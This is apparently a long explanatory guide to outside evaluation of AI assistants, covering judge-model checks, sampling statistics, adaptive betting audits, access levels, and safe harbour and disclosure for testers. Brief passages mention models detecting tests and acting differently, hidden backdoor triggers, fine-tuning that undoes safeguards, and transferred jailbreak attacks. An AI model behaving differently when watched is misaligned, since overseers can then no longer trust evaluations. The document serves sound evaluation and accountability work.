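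Some limits of the original Bloom matter whichever version the evaluator uses. Gupta and colleagues don't recommend it for checking objective facts, such as whether a difficult piece of mathematics is right, because the judge may lack the knowledge to do so. Bloom also simulates users and tools. If a retailer's real catalogue search puts the retailer's own kettles at the top and the simulated search doesn't, the test would miss the bias.

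Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In the four tests that Gupta and colleagues published, three Claude 4.5 models and Grok 4 repeatedly showed signs of this evaluation awareness. The judge can flag such transcripts, but only if the awareness shows in them. Removing the flagged and unrealistic transcripts slightly raised the measured rate of self-preference in Sonnet 4.5. Dish, Anthropic's add-on for Petri, tries to make tests more convincing by using a model's real instructions and the software that normally surrounds it. An outside evaluator would need the developer to share any of these that aren't public.

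### How a requester can check the test

A requester who can't program can still check most of this by reading. *PsychoSafe* (2026) is a good example to follow. Two people independently scored 50 responses without seeing the judge's scores. Their scores mostly matched the judge's on whether a response refused the request or pointed to outside help. But on whether a response had a sound basis in psychology, the judge's scores averaged 0.56 points higher than one person's and 0.94 higher than the other's. The two people might have missed this difference if they had seen the judge's scores first.

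The association could do something similar for its flattery test:

1. Before the full run, staff read the rubric and at least 30 scenarios. They remove any that a real shopper would never bring up or that practically ask for flattery.
2. The evaluator runs a small pilot with two different models writing the scenarios and playing the shopper. If the results differ widely, the evaluator finds out why before going on, and reports both.
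3. After the full run, someone who hasn't seen the results draws 40 transcripts at random from those the judge flagged and 40 from the rest. A plain random sample might contain only a handful of flagged ones.
4. Two members of staff score all 80 separately, in mixed order and without the judge's scores. They answer "yes", "no" or "not sure", then discuss the cases where they differ.
5. They compare their answers with the judge's, separately for the flagged and unflagged transcripts.

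Suppose the judge flags 100 of 1,000 transcripts for flattery, a rate of 10%. The readers agree with it on 32 of the 40 flagged transcripts they check, and they find flattery in 4 of the 40 that it passed. They therefore agree with the judge on 68 of the 80, or 85%, but the judge's rate can still be well below the true one. If the samples are typical, about 80 of the 100 flagged transcripts contain flattery, and so do about 90 of the 900 others, which makes 170 transcripts, or 17%. This estimate is rough because more than half of it comes from the four passed transcripts in which the readers found flattery.

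The readers should then examine the cases the judge missed. If it missed compliments about a shopper's taste, for instance, the evaluator can add these to the rubric and have the judge score everything again. Staff then need a new sample, because the evaluator has adjusted the rubric to fit the old one. An evaluator with a statistician can also use a framework for assessing judge models that the UK's AI Security Institute published in July 2025. If two careful readers still can't agree on what counts as flattery, a better judge model won't help, because the problem is in the definition.

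## What a small number of tests can prove

Even if two careful readers agree on every transcript, the association has seen only a sample of what the assistant does. Another 100 pairs of listings would give somewhat different counts. Statisticians call this variation sampling error, and the calculations below estimate how much of a result it could explain. They assume that the definition and the scoring are sound.

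### The 100 pairs

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the association runs its flip test on 100 pairs and gets a clear pick every time. In 76 pairs, the assistant recommends the same listing whichever brand name it carries. In 18 pairs the recommendation follows the retailer's name, and in 6 it follows the rival's. The net skew towards the retailer is 18 − 6 = 12 pairs in 100, or 12 percentage points.

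To estimate the sampling error, each pair is scored +1 if it shifts towards the retailer, −1 if it shifts away and 0 if nothing changes. The standard error is the square root of the variance of these scores divided by the number of pairs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives this formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for two versions of one scenario. Here the standard error is √(0.228 / 100), or about 4.8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, from about 3 to 21 points, so the bias could be slight or nearly twice as large as measured.

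A sign test checks whether there is a bias at all. It ignores the 76 unchanged pairs and treats the other 24 as coin tosses. An assistant with no preference would produce a split of 18 to 6, or a more uneven one in either direction, in about one in 44 tests, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.02. This is not the probability that the assistant is unbiased. The result is fragile, because with the earlier figures of 18 and 8 the p-value would be 0.08, which most researchers wouldn't count as significant.

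Quoting only the 18% would hide all of this, because the same 18% can go with very different results:

| Towards the retailer | Away from it | Net skew | 95% interval | Sign-test p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 18 | 0 points | −12 to 12 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 12 | 6 points | −5 to 17 | 0.36 |
| 18 | 6 | 12 points | 3 to 21 | 0.02 |
| 18 | 0 | 18 points | 10 to 26 | less than 0.0001 |

A statistically significant result can fall short of the threshold for alarm. The association set that threshold at a 10-point difference from two other assistants in the share of answers that pick the retailer's name. A 12-point skew between pairs is only 6 points in that share, with an interval from about 1 to 11. If the other assistants pick the name half the time, the association has good evidence of a bias but can't tell whether it reaches the threshold.

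More pairs would narrow the interval, but slowly. Miller's sample-size formula suggests that the association would need about 125 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true skew of 12 points. It would need over 500 for a skew of 6 points, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed.

Repeated runs help less than new pairs. The association's full plan runs each of its 150 pairs five times, but the sample size is still 150. The evaluator should average the five runs of each pair and calculate the standard error from the 150 averages, since five answers about the same two kettles aren't independent evidence. In one of Miller's examples, asking every question twice cuts the variance by a third and asking it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

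These formulas also rely on an approximation that works best with large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tried it on simulated tests with known true scores. With 100 questions and one model, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller tests. They recommend Bayesian intervals, or the Wilson interval for a simple percentage. Both take a few lines of code.

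### When nothing goes wrong

The usual formula for a confidence interval does not work if the evaluator finds no failures. The estimated variance is then zero, so the interval has no width and the result looks certain.

Suppose the association tests for flattery in 100 independent conversations and finds none. If the true rate of flattery is *r*, the chance of finding none in *n* conversations is (1 − *r*)^*n*. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) applies the same formula to small medical trials in which no patient has a side effect. It calculates the highest rate that would still give at least a 5% chance of that result, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 100 conversations this is 2.95%, so the true rate of flattery could still be about 3% even though the test found none.

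If nothing goes wrong in *n* runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. This shortcut, called the rule of three, works well for samples of more than 30. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Clean runs | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean runs, or about 4,700 runs if one fails. With 100 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. A consumer association could probably accept that rate for flattering remarks about a user's taste in appliances, but a charity worried about suicide advice couldn't.

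The limit also assumes that the evaluator would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for side effects before trusting its report that there were none. If a judge model misses half of all flattery, 100 transcripts with no flags are compatible with a true rate of about 6%.

### Why near-copies count for less

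All these figures hold only if the scenarios are independent. Suppose the evaluator writes ten scenarios and makes ten versions of each by changing the shopper's name and budget. If the assistant favours the retailer in one version, it will probably do so in the other nine, so the association learns much less from these 100 results than it would from 100 independent scenarios.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect by repeatedly drawing sets of 100 school mathematics problems built from templates and recording how much a model's score varied from set to set. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from only ten templates.

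The standard correction is to divide the number of tests by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions per scenario and *ρ* measures how similar their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The result is the equivalent number of independent tests. In Qiu's mathematics problems, *ρ* was about 0.74. With ten versions per scenario, the design effect is therefore about 7.7, and 100 problems are equivalent to about 13 independent ones.

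Similar tasks are a much smaller problem in other tests. Qiu also examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, and tasks from the same project had little in common (*ρ* was about 0.04). Forty tasks from two projects still gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random. But if the association's 100 pairs were ten versions each of ten scenarios, even a modest *ρ* of 0.1 would widen the interval around its 12-point skew to between −1 and 25, and the association could no longer rule out a skew of zero.

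Evaluators can correct for this afterwards by treating each group of related scenarios as a unit. On one reading test, Miller found that the corrected standard error was three times the ordinary one. But the correction is unreliable with few groups, and it can't work with only one because there are no other groups to compare it with. It is better to write more scenarios that really differ, with products such as kettles, headphones and bed linen, and different kinds of shopper.

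Sampling error is only one source of uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that ordinary intervals leave out disagreement between judge models and the effect of prompt wording. In its examples, averaging several judges reduced uncertainty more than any other single change. Judge disagreement affects the flattery test more, because counting which kettle the assistant picked needs no judge.

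### Choosing tests along the way

So far the association has fixed its scenarios and their number in advance. People rarely investigate a suspicion that way. They usually try a scenario, notice that the assistant seems to flatter people who are buying gifts, try more scenarios about gifts, and stop when they are convinced or run out of money. This is often a sensible way to find a fault, but it makes ordinary statistics unreliable in two ways.

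Stopping a test as soon as the result is significant makes false alarms more likely. With a significance threshold of 0.05, an unbiased assistant would raise a false alarm in 5% of tests if the evaluator checks the result only once. An evaluator who checks after every 20 pairs has several chances to get a false alarm. With five evenly spaced checks, the rate rises to about 14%. An evaluator who keeps testing and checking forever is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if the assistant is unbiased.

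The choice of cases is also a problem. A deliberate search for failures doesn't measure how common they are, so it isn't clear what a p-value from those cases would mean.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, propose a way to draw valid conclusions from this kind of search. They call the evaluator the auditor, and define a failure mode as a group of cases that makes up at least a minimum share of use, such as 5%, and in which the system's success rate falls below a required level. The auditor then tests two opposing hypotheses:

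- The model's hypothesis is that no failure mode exists, because every group above the minimum size meets the required level.
- The auditor's hypothesis is that the auditor's own way of searching will settle on a failure mode within a budget of *m* cases.

A small number of tests can show that a system has a failure mode, but if they find none, they show only that the system passed this particular audit.

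### Testing by betting

In this method, an auditor starts with a stake of 1 and, before each case, bets against the claim that the system is reliable. The odds are set so that the auditor can't expect to make money if the claim is true, so large winnings are evidence against it. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, calls the winnings an "e-value".

Suppose the retailer claims that its assistant gives an unflattering, honest answer at least 90% of the time in every common kind of conversation. The association suspects that the rate in conversations about gifts is closer to 70%. After each gift conversation, the association multiplies its stake by the probability of the result if the rate is 70%, divided by the probability of the same result if the rate is 90%. A failure multiplies the stake by 0.30 / 0.10 = 3, and a success multiplies it by 0.70 / 0.90,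 or about 0.78.

If the true rate is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 = 1, so the game is fair. If the true rate is higher, the association loses money on average. Here is one possible run:

| Conversation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | success | success | failure | success | failure | success | failure | success | failure |
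| Stake | 0.78 | 0.60 | 1.81 | 1.41 | 4.23 | 3.29 | 9.88 | 7.68 | 23.05 |

After four failures and five successes, the stake is about 23. A 5% error rate requires a stake of at least 1 / 0.05 = 20, so the association can stop testing and reject the retailer's claim.

The bar of 20 times the stake remains valid however often the association checks. If more than 5% of players could reach it in a fair game, they could all stop there, and players would on average finish with more than their stake, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance of *ever* reaching the bar in a fair game is therefore at most 5%. This limit holds even if the association checks after every conversation, switches from gifts to kitchen appliances, or stops because its money has run out.

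The association must choose the group and the odds before it sees the next answer, draw the conversation at random from that group, and count every result. It can't pick the most damaging prompt it knows and present it as a typical gift conversation. If an AI model writes the conversations, the finding applies to the mix it writes, which may contain more of some situations than real life does.

The choice of odds affects how long the test takes. If the true success rate is 70%, as the association guessed, the test will need about 20 conversations on average. If the rate is 80%, the assistant still falls short of the retailer's promise, but the stake grows so slowly that the test would need roughly 160. Early successes also lengthen the test. If the first ten conversations all succeed, the stake falls to 0.08, and the association would then need six failures in a row to reach 20.

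A flip test can use the same idea. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how AI models read financial charts, includes a betting test for paired scenarios. Suppose the association had decided in advance to bet half its stake on each pair shifting towards the retailer. A shift towards the retailer multiplies the stake by 1.5, a shift away multiplies it by 0.5, and an unchanged pick leaves it unchanged. With 18 shifts towards the retailer and 6 away, the association finishes with 23 and clears the bar. But half was the best possible bet for this result, and betting a fifth each time would have left it with only 7. The test also checks for bias in only one direction. Checking both at the same overall error rate would raise the bar to 40. An evaluator who can fix the number of pairs in advance, and stick to it, will usually do better with the ordinary test.

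### How well adaptive auditing works

Zhou and colleagues tried several versions of the betting test. The most successful one adjusts the predicted failure rate as results come in. It also splits the stake between bets that start at different times, so a few wasted cases at the start don't ruin the audit.

The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions. The researchers simulated which answers were right, so they knew where the faults were. They required 85% accuracy. They made some versions of the model worse at chemistry, with accuracy of 25–40% in the most faulty version and 60–77% in the least faulty. The auditor could check at most 250 questions and didn't know which subject each belonged to. It had to learn from the results which questions the model was likely to get wrong, then check similar ones.

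Over 100 repetitions of each set-up, this adaptive auditor detected the faults far more reliably than auditors that followed a fixed plan. When the model had no fault, none of the methods reported one. An auditor that already knew where the weakness was could finish in as few as 15 to 25 questions, which is encouraging for requesters, who often have a good idea of where to look.

The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' lives, such as housing problems and drug use, from hospital notes. Human experts had checked 81 notes in 28 categories, a total of 2,268 results. The system agreed with them 88% of the time, above the required 83%. But agreement fell below 83% in 11 categories and was only 58% in the worst. A test of average performance would have missed this. The adaptive auditor sampled the weaker categories more often, with a correlation of −0.84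 between accuracy and sampling frequency.

Both experiments used an automated auditor, and the first used simulated faults. Zhou and colleagues leave for future research how well the method works when people help choose the cases, which is how most requesters would want to use it.

### Failing proves more than passing

One confirmed failure mode refutes the claim that a system is reliable in every common situation, no matter how clever or lucky the auditor was in finding it, as long as the auditor followed the rules of the bet. A single confirmed transcript refutes a claim that something never happens. But the betting test doesn't measure how bad the failure is, so the association should run a fresh set of randomly chosen gift conversations if it wants to publish a rate.

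Passing takes longer than failing and proves less. Zhou and colleagues show that no valid test can reliably declare a pass before the auditor has used up the budget of *m* cases, because the search might still succeed at the last moment. The auditor can start betting that the success rate is high enough only after that. If the required rate is 90% and the auditor bets on 97%, each success multiplies the stake by 1.08, so it takes 40 successes in a row to reach 20. With a budget of 40 cases, the assistant therefore needs about 80 cases to pass, though it could have failed after three.

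Even then, the result may reflect a poor search. In the first experiment, the auditors with fixed plans frequently passed models that had a fault, because they rarely found it. These passes were mathematically correct, since the models had survived those particular audits, but they did not prove that the models were reliable. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing is equivalent to being reliable only if the auditor is certain to home in on a failure mode whenever one exists, and only as the budget grows without limit. No real test has an unlimited budget, and the condition on the auditor is hard to verify.

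A requester can at least ask for evidence that the evaluator is competent. The evaluator could plant a fault in a similar model, as Gupta and colleagues did to check Bloom, and see how often the search finds it. If the search finds a planted 20% failure rate nine times out of ten, a pass is decent evidence that the tested model doesn't have a fault of that size and kind.

Passing a test for flattery also doesn't rule out problems that nobody thought to look for. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that the next session with an AI system will reveal a new kind of failure. They tried their method on records of people working with coding agents, in which they had identified 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show with 95% confidence that this chance was below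 10%. Ruling out a 10% rate of one named failure with the same confidence takes only 29 clean runs. The comparison is a little unfair, because new failures were turning up in about 15% of sessions at first and part of the wait was for that rate to fall. It still gives an idea of how much less testing a requester needs when asking about a single concern.

Li and colleagues also tried using an imperfect labeller to decide which sessions had failed, and checking only some of its decisions against trusted labels, which in this experiment came from an AI judge, not from people. They needed fewer trusted labels (896) but more sessions in total (8,943), because the method has to allow for the imperfect labeller's mistakes. They acknowledge that no test based on samples, however many clean runs it includes, can set an upper limit on the expected damage from a failure that is rare enough never to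 appear in testing but could do unlimited harm.

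## What an outside evaluator needs to see

So far the evaluator has had the same access as a customer, sending messages and counting the answers. The evaluator can't learn by counting answers whether a bias came from the model's training or from the retailer's instructions, or which books the model learned from. A requester with that kind of concern has to get more access or ask a narrower question.

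### Levels of access

The usual terms come from software testing, apart from the last one in the table.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | A question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and read outputs | Does the assistant pick a kettle more often when it carries the retailer's name? |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word | How close did the assistant come to picking the other kettle? |
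| White-box | Everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and the ability to train it further | Could someone easily bring back a dangerous ability that the developer tried to remove? |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, details of how the company uses the model, and its own test results | Did the retailer reward the assistant for selling its own brand? |

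An evaluator can have outside-the-box access alongside any of the other kinds. For example, the retailer could show the laboratory its instructions to the assistant without revealing anything inside the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) also describes "de facto white-box" access, which lets an evaluator run any analysis on the weights but not copy them.

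### Is black-box access enough?

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper in January 2024, the voluntary outside audits of leading private models had relied on black-box access, as far as the public knew, with at most a little documentation. They argue that this isn't enough for a rigorous audit:

1. A system accepts so many possible inputs that an evaluator can try only a tiny share of them and has to guess which ones matter.
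2. Outputs alone don't reveal why a system failed.
3. Access to the model's internals and the developer's records exposes failures and causes that black-box testing misses.
4. Developers can give this access without much extra risk of leaks.
5. A rigorous audit therefore needs more than black-box access.

The number of possible inputs makes it very hard to show that a system *never* does something. A model may contain a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input includes a particular trigger, and ordinary test questions would almost certainly miss it. The number of inputs is less of a problem when measuring a rate. The 150 pairs in the association's full plan leave out nearly every possible shopping conversation, but they support an estimate for a defined range of conversations if the evaluator samples them fairly from that range.

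Outputs alone also don't show why a system produced them. A language model's explanation of an answer often doesn't match how it reached that answer, and an outsider can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. This matters most to whoever has to fix the fault, because training a model on the examples it got wrong may hide the problem without removing its cause. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which a small amount of further training on harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures.

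The best evidence that deeper access helps evaluators find more failures comes from deliberate attacks. With white-box access, an evaluator can calculate which changes to a prompt bring the model closer to a forbidden answer, instead of guessing. Researchers produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights are private, by calculating them on freely available models and then trying them on the private ones. But prompts written by people were also among the most effective, and the calculated ones often look like gibberish. Calculated attacks matter to someone testing a safeguard that criminals will try to break, but they are no use to the association, because shoppers don't type gibberish.

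Casper and colleagues also suggest a white-box test for flattery, such as a model adjusting its answers to suit a user who mentions being a conservative. The evaluator trains a simple program to guess the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the program can't, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics, and this result is stronger evidence than many fair-looking transcripts. But a model that has just read "I'm a conservative" will probably hold some trace of it, and finding the trace doesn't prove that it affects the answer. The researchers accept that such methods are imperfect.

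The developer's internal test results show an evaluator what the company has already checked, so the money can go to other tests. The evaluator can also use details of the training to decide where to look, for example if an unrepresentative group of people supplied the training examples. Researchers who searched popular training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked.

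The conclusion is convincing for a broad audit meant to reassure the public about a whole system, but too strong for a targeted evaluation of something users can see in the answers. Casper and colleagues also conclude that every report should state what access the evaluator had. This applies to targeted evaluations too, because readers can conclude little from a clean result without knowing what the evaluator could examine.

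### Leaks and trade secrets

Developers worry that deeper access will leak their models or methods. A competitor could profit from a leak, and a criminal could remove the safeguards from a stolen model. In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated and propose several safeguards:

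- The evaluator works through an interface that runs analyses on the developer's servers, so the weights never leave them. The evaluator could also practise on a mock model first and then send in the finished test.
- The evaluator works on the developer's premises in a secure room, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Some embedded assessments could work this way.
- Contracts and laws bind the evaluator to secrecy and forbid conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors.

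They add that a developer's employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, because competitors regularly recruit them.

This is a reasonable answer, but in 2024 the safeguards weren't ready for general use. Some harmless-looking measurements would let a skilled person reconstruct the weights, so the company and the auditors would need a way to settle disputes about individual requests. Nobody had worked out how to make an interface comprehensive, flexible and secure at once. It was also unclear whether a company could give visiting auditors as strong a reason to keep secrets as its own staff have.

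Besides leaks, developers may worry that deeper access could expose poor performance or careless management, with legal consequences. A developer with something to hide has the most reason to refuse, so voluntary access will tend to miss the cases where it would be most useful.

### What each kind of evidence can support

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, start from the other end and ask what evidence no audit can do without. They consider what an evaluator could learn from each part of a developer's work:

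- The training data can show that a group of people is missing or that the company handled private information badly. It can't show how the finished model behaves, because the same data can produce very different models.
- The training procedure shows what the developer rewarded. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's own data scientists found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The company didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An earlier audit might have made Facebook justify the weighting, but the weighting alone wouldn't have revealed its effect.
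- The "skeleton" of a system shows how its parts fit together, without the learned weights. When X published the skeleton of its recommendation system, people could see that about half the posts in a feed came from accounts the user didn't follow.
- The trained model shows how this particular system behaves, and black-box access is enough to observe that.

Cen and Alur therefore treat black-box access as the minimum. It protects most trade secrets, costs less than the alternatives and lets an evaluator run the same test on systems built in different ways. It can't reveal the developer's intent, which often matters in US law. They accept that some audits need more, but think full access to the development process is often unnecessary. This is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues say, because black-box access can be the minimum and still not be enough.

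Cen and Alur go too far in claiming that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. A model may detect that it is being tested and respond differently, and a developer that learns the test scenarios can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Cen and Alur themselves list protection against manipulation as future work.

Their most useful idea for a requester concerns the burden of proof. They write a requirement as a function *g*, and a system *f* complies if *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. For the shopping assistant, *g* could be the retailer's excess share of recommendations minus the 10-point threshold. An evaluator can presume that the assistant complies until the evidence shows that *g*(*f*) > 0, or presume that it doesn't comply until the evidence shows that *g*(*f*) ≤ 0.

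With a small sample, the verdict can depend on whether the evaluator presumes compliance or non-compliance. The smaller version of the flip test, with 100 pairs instead of the planned 150, found a bias but couldn't show whether it reached the threshold, so the retailer would pass under the first presumption and fail under the second.

Who has the burden of proof also affects how much access a company will offer. A company gains by releasing as little as possible if the evaluator has to prove a fault, but it has a reason to open its records if it must prove that its system is acceptable. A charity can't require that proof from a developer, but a legislator could, and so could a supermarket chain that refuses to buy an assistant without it.

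### Three concerns and the access they need

Suppose a hotel's customers complain that its booking assistant is rude. Black-box access is enough to test this, because the harm is in words that the customers can read. The evaluator defines rudeness, sends the assistant a range of ordinary and bad-tempered messages, and has people score the replies. This can establish how often the assistant is rude in those situations, and a flip test can show whether it is ruder to people who write in broken English. These tests won't reveal the cause, but the hotel can look for that itself.

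A preference trained into a model is harder to test for, especially if the developer wants to hide it. With black-box access, a flip test can show that the retailer's name changes the assistant's choices, and by how much, but not where the preference came from. The developer may have rewarded it in training, the model may have learned it from articles praising the brand, or the retailer may have written it into the instructions.

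The preference might also appear only in a situation that nobody tested, such as when a shopper mentions a particular rival. A clean result would then rule out only a large preference in the tested conversations. An evaluator with white-box access could look for the part of the model that responds to the brand, alter it and see whether the recommendations change. But these methods are still imperfect, so finding nothing wouldn't clear the developer. Training records could settle more. Examples that consistently rewarded the house brand would be strong evidence of the preference's source, and an internal document might show whether anyone intended it.

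Suppose a novelist suspects that a developer trained its model on her book without permission. If the model reproduces several pages word for word with web search switched off, it almost certainly learned from a copy. Reproducing a few famous lines or knowing the plot is much weaker evidence, because the model could have learned those from reviews, fan sites or summaries. If it reproduces nothing, she has learned very little, since a model doesn't memorise everything in its training data.

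Someone has to search the training data to settle the question. The novelist is asking about the data itself, so it doesn't matter that data can't predict a model's behaviour. The evaluator needs to know that the developer has supplied the complete data for the right version of the model. Even confirming that the data contains a copy of the novelist's work wouldn't settle whether the developer broke the law. Casper and colleagues note that the legal dispute over fair use, the US exception that permits some copying, was still unresolved in 2024.

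### What lies between the user and the model

Outside evaluators often use the API because it is easy to automate. But in a finished product, a message may pass through parts such as memory, document searches and filters before it reaches the model, and the answer may pass through more on the way back. Neumann and Singh call these parts the "middle layers" in *Caught in the Cascade*.

They illustrate the problem with an imaginary mental-health chatbot. A user writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". The chatbot's memory adds recent messages about deadlines and working late, which makes the chatbot apply its guidelines for workplace counselling. A safety filter combines all this with its own risk rules and escalates the case as possible burnout. Testing the model alone would show that it can recognise distress, and testing the finished chatbot would show the escalation, but neither test would show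 how the memory, guidelines and filter together turned a passing remark into a serious case.

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, a later paper by Neumann and Singh, explains why a better view of the model doesn't solve this. Different companies often control different parts of a system, and each usually sees only its own. Even when anyone can download the model, the software around it may remain private. The parts can also change one another's effects, so testing each one separately may miss a fault that occurs only when two of them are combined. The argument is conceptual, and the paper doesn't measure how often this happens. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found little overlap between the sources in website and API answers, which shows that the two can differ a great deal.

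An API test of the shopping assistant could miss an instruction to promote the house brand, a catalogue search that puts it first, and a memory that the shopper bought it last time. An API test can also make a product look worse than it is, because a filter in the app might catch self-harm advice that the model would give. This is one reason the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 53% figure applies to the model and not the app.

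The association should therefore test the product first. If it finds a bias, it could send the same scenarios through the API. If both use the same model, a smaller bias through the API would suggest that other parts of the product add to the bias. With the retailer's help, the evaluator could switch those parts on and off in a test copy. Four parts have 16 possible combinations, so testing every combination quickly becomes expensive, but switching off only one part at a time could miss the faults that Neumann and Singh describe.

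### Testing without permission

An evaluator with black-box access may still be breaking the developer's rules. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Leading companies' terms of service generally forbid trying to produce harmful output or get around safeguards, which many safety tests have to do. A company can close the account of someone who breaks its terms, or sue them. The researchers found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven.

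"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. One of the paper's authors, the artist Reid Southen, had shown that Midjourney's image generator produced what he and a colleague called visual plagiarism. Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning. Lost subscriptions can quickly cost a tester hundreds of dollars.

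Lawsuits were a more distant but plausible threat. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows a company to sue someone for using its computers without authorisation. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical protections on copyrighted work. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over its articles, OpenAI argued in its motion to dismiss that the newspaper's research into the model amounted to hacking. The novelist might want legal advice before she tries to extract her book.

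According to Longpre and colleagues, these risks led researchers to delay work, share findings only with a small circle or choose safer topics. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, all of whom had gone ahead with such research, so it couldn't show how many others had given up.

The risk of breaking a rule depends on the concern being tested. The association's questions about kettles are ordinary, but it should still check the retailer's terms for limits on automated use. A charity that asks for self-harm advice while posing as a child is much more likely to break a rule.

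### A safe harbour for testers

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises to people who test in good faith: a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue them, and a technical safe harbour, which is a promise not to penalise their accounts, or at least to offer a transparent appeal and restore any accounts suspended by mistake. In return, testers would protect other people's data, avoid disrupting the service and report what they find promptly. They would also keep dangerous details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

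To address the objection that criminals would claim to be researchers, the proposal bases protection on conduct, so anyone who broke the rules would lose it. The company would not have the final say on what counts as good faith. To reduce favouritism, universities or non-profits could decide who gets a research account and take responsibility for misuse, but this would work badly if developers accepted only friendly institutions. A company can't protect a tester from criminal law, and in some countries producing certain images is a crime even as part of a test.

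OpenAI read an early draft and extended its existing protection for security researchers to cover "academic model safety research", but the scope remained unclear. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* still reported that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection. Over 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter asking for it. Some of the same researchers wrote the brief, and it relies on their earlier review, so it doesn't independently confirm the finding.

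HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security faults, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Organisations that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith testing, to make limited exceptions to their terms of service, and to support the researcher if someone else sues. The announcement doesn't name any organisation that has adopted it. It lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but customers choose whether to adopt the safe harbour.

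The protection also covers only systems the adopting organisation owns or controls. If the retailer signs up but licenses its model from another company, that company has not made the same promise.

Government protection is even narrower. CyberScoop notes that in 2022 the US Department of Justice stopped seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research. That policy concerns security flaws, and an assistant flattering shoppers or recommending one kettle over others isn't a security flaw in the usual sense.

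### Where to send the result

An outsider who finds a fault also needs somewhere to report it. OpenAI invites reports of security vulnerabilities and pays for some of them, but a biased recommendation isn't a security vulnerability.

*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes a similar process for other faults, with adjudication to decide which reports are valid. It defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. That definition would cover the hotel assistant's rudeness, but if the retailer deliberately made its assistant favour the house brand, the bias wouldn't count as a flaw.

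In 2025, Longpre and other researchers proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a centre to coordinate disclosure. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes the existing choice as emailing the developer privately, which the developer may ignore, or shaming the developer publicly on social media. Longpre says neither ensures a fix. The researchers planned a prototype website and were discussing a pilot of the centre.

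Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, from July 2026, describes FLARE-AI, a public site where anyone can fill in a form to report an AI flaw or incident. The site turns each submission into a standard report and sends it to recipients such as the developer, a government agency, an incident database or an independent body that can coordinate a fix. The association could send its findings to both the retailer and the model's maker in this format, which would help if neither knows whose part caused the bias. But filing a report doesn't oblige anyone to act on it.

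### Asking a question without seeing the data

The retailer's records of real conversations could answer questions that no set of test scenarios can, but they contain customers' private information. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, offers a way to query such records without handing them over. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* explains how this works with its program PySyft:

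1. The owner loads the real data onto its own server, together with a mock version that has the same structure but invented contents.
2. The evaluator downloads the mock version and uses it to write and try out the analysis.
3. The evaluator submits the code, and the owner reviews it.
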